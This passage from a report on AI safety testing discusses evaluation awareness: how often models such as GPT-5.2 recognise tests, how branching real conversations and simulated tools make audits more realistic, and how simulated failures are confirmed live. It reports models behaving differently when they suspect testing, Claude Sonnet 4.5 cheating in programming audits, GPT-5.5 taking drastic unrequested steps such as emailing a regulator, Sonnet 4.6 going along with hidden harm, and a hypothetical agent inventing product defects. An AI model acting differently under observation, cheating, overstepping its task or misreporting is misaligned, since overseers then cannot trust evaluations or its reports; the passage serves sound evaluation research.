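Williams and colleagues found an even clearer difference, with GPT-5.2 labelling at least 98.9% of runs from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it often cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider during the task whether it is being tested. In 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested.

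Evidence on whether this changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and a 2026 study of open models in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers. The effect may depend on the model and the task. One outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

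Some developers compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates for both, except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The developers warn that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Branching from a real conversation removes many clues that the model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, their three measures of test recognition were all within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in normal use. Tools are harder to simulate because their results have to be consistent with earlier ones. For programming tasks by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers gave the tool simulator the original run, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only network access. A judge then mistook the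 simulated continuation for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, up from 11.6% without these aids. Few outside testers have comparable data.

### Confirming failures in more realistic settings

One reply to the objection is that the tester doesn't have to rely on the simulation alone. They can search for failures in many simulated branches, which take few resources to run, and then try to reproduce those failures in a more realistic environment. This worked in Kissane and colleagues' programming audits, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often after the audits became more realistic.

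Other failures disappear when audits are more realistic. In ordinary Petri audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the more realistic audits did not create the blunt situations that triggered this, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. The opposite happened with Sonnet 4.6, which refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits but more often went along with harm hidden in routine work.

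Checking simulated failures in realistic tests can rule out false alarms, but it can't find failures that never appeared in the simulation. Testers therefore also need to run some realistic tests of behaviour that looked fine in simulation.

Suppose the simulated agent makes up a defect in 6 of 50 branches. The tester can first repeat the situation with the agent's real software and messages from real customers, and then with real orders at the live shop. If the true rate is also 12%, ten live returns have about a 72% chance of showing the failure at least once, so ten returns without a made-up defect wouldn't rule it out.
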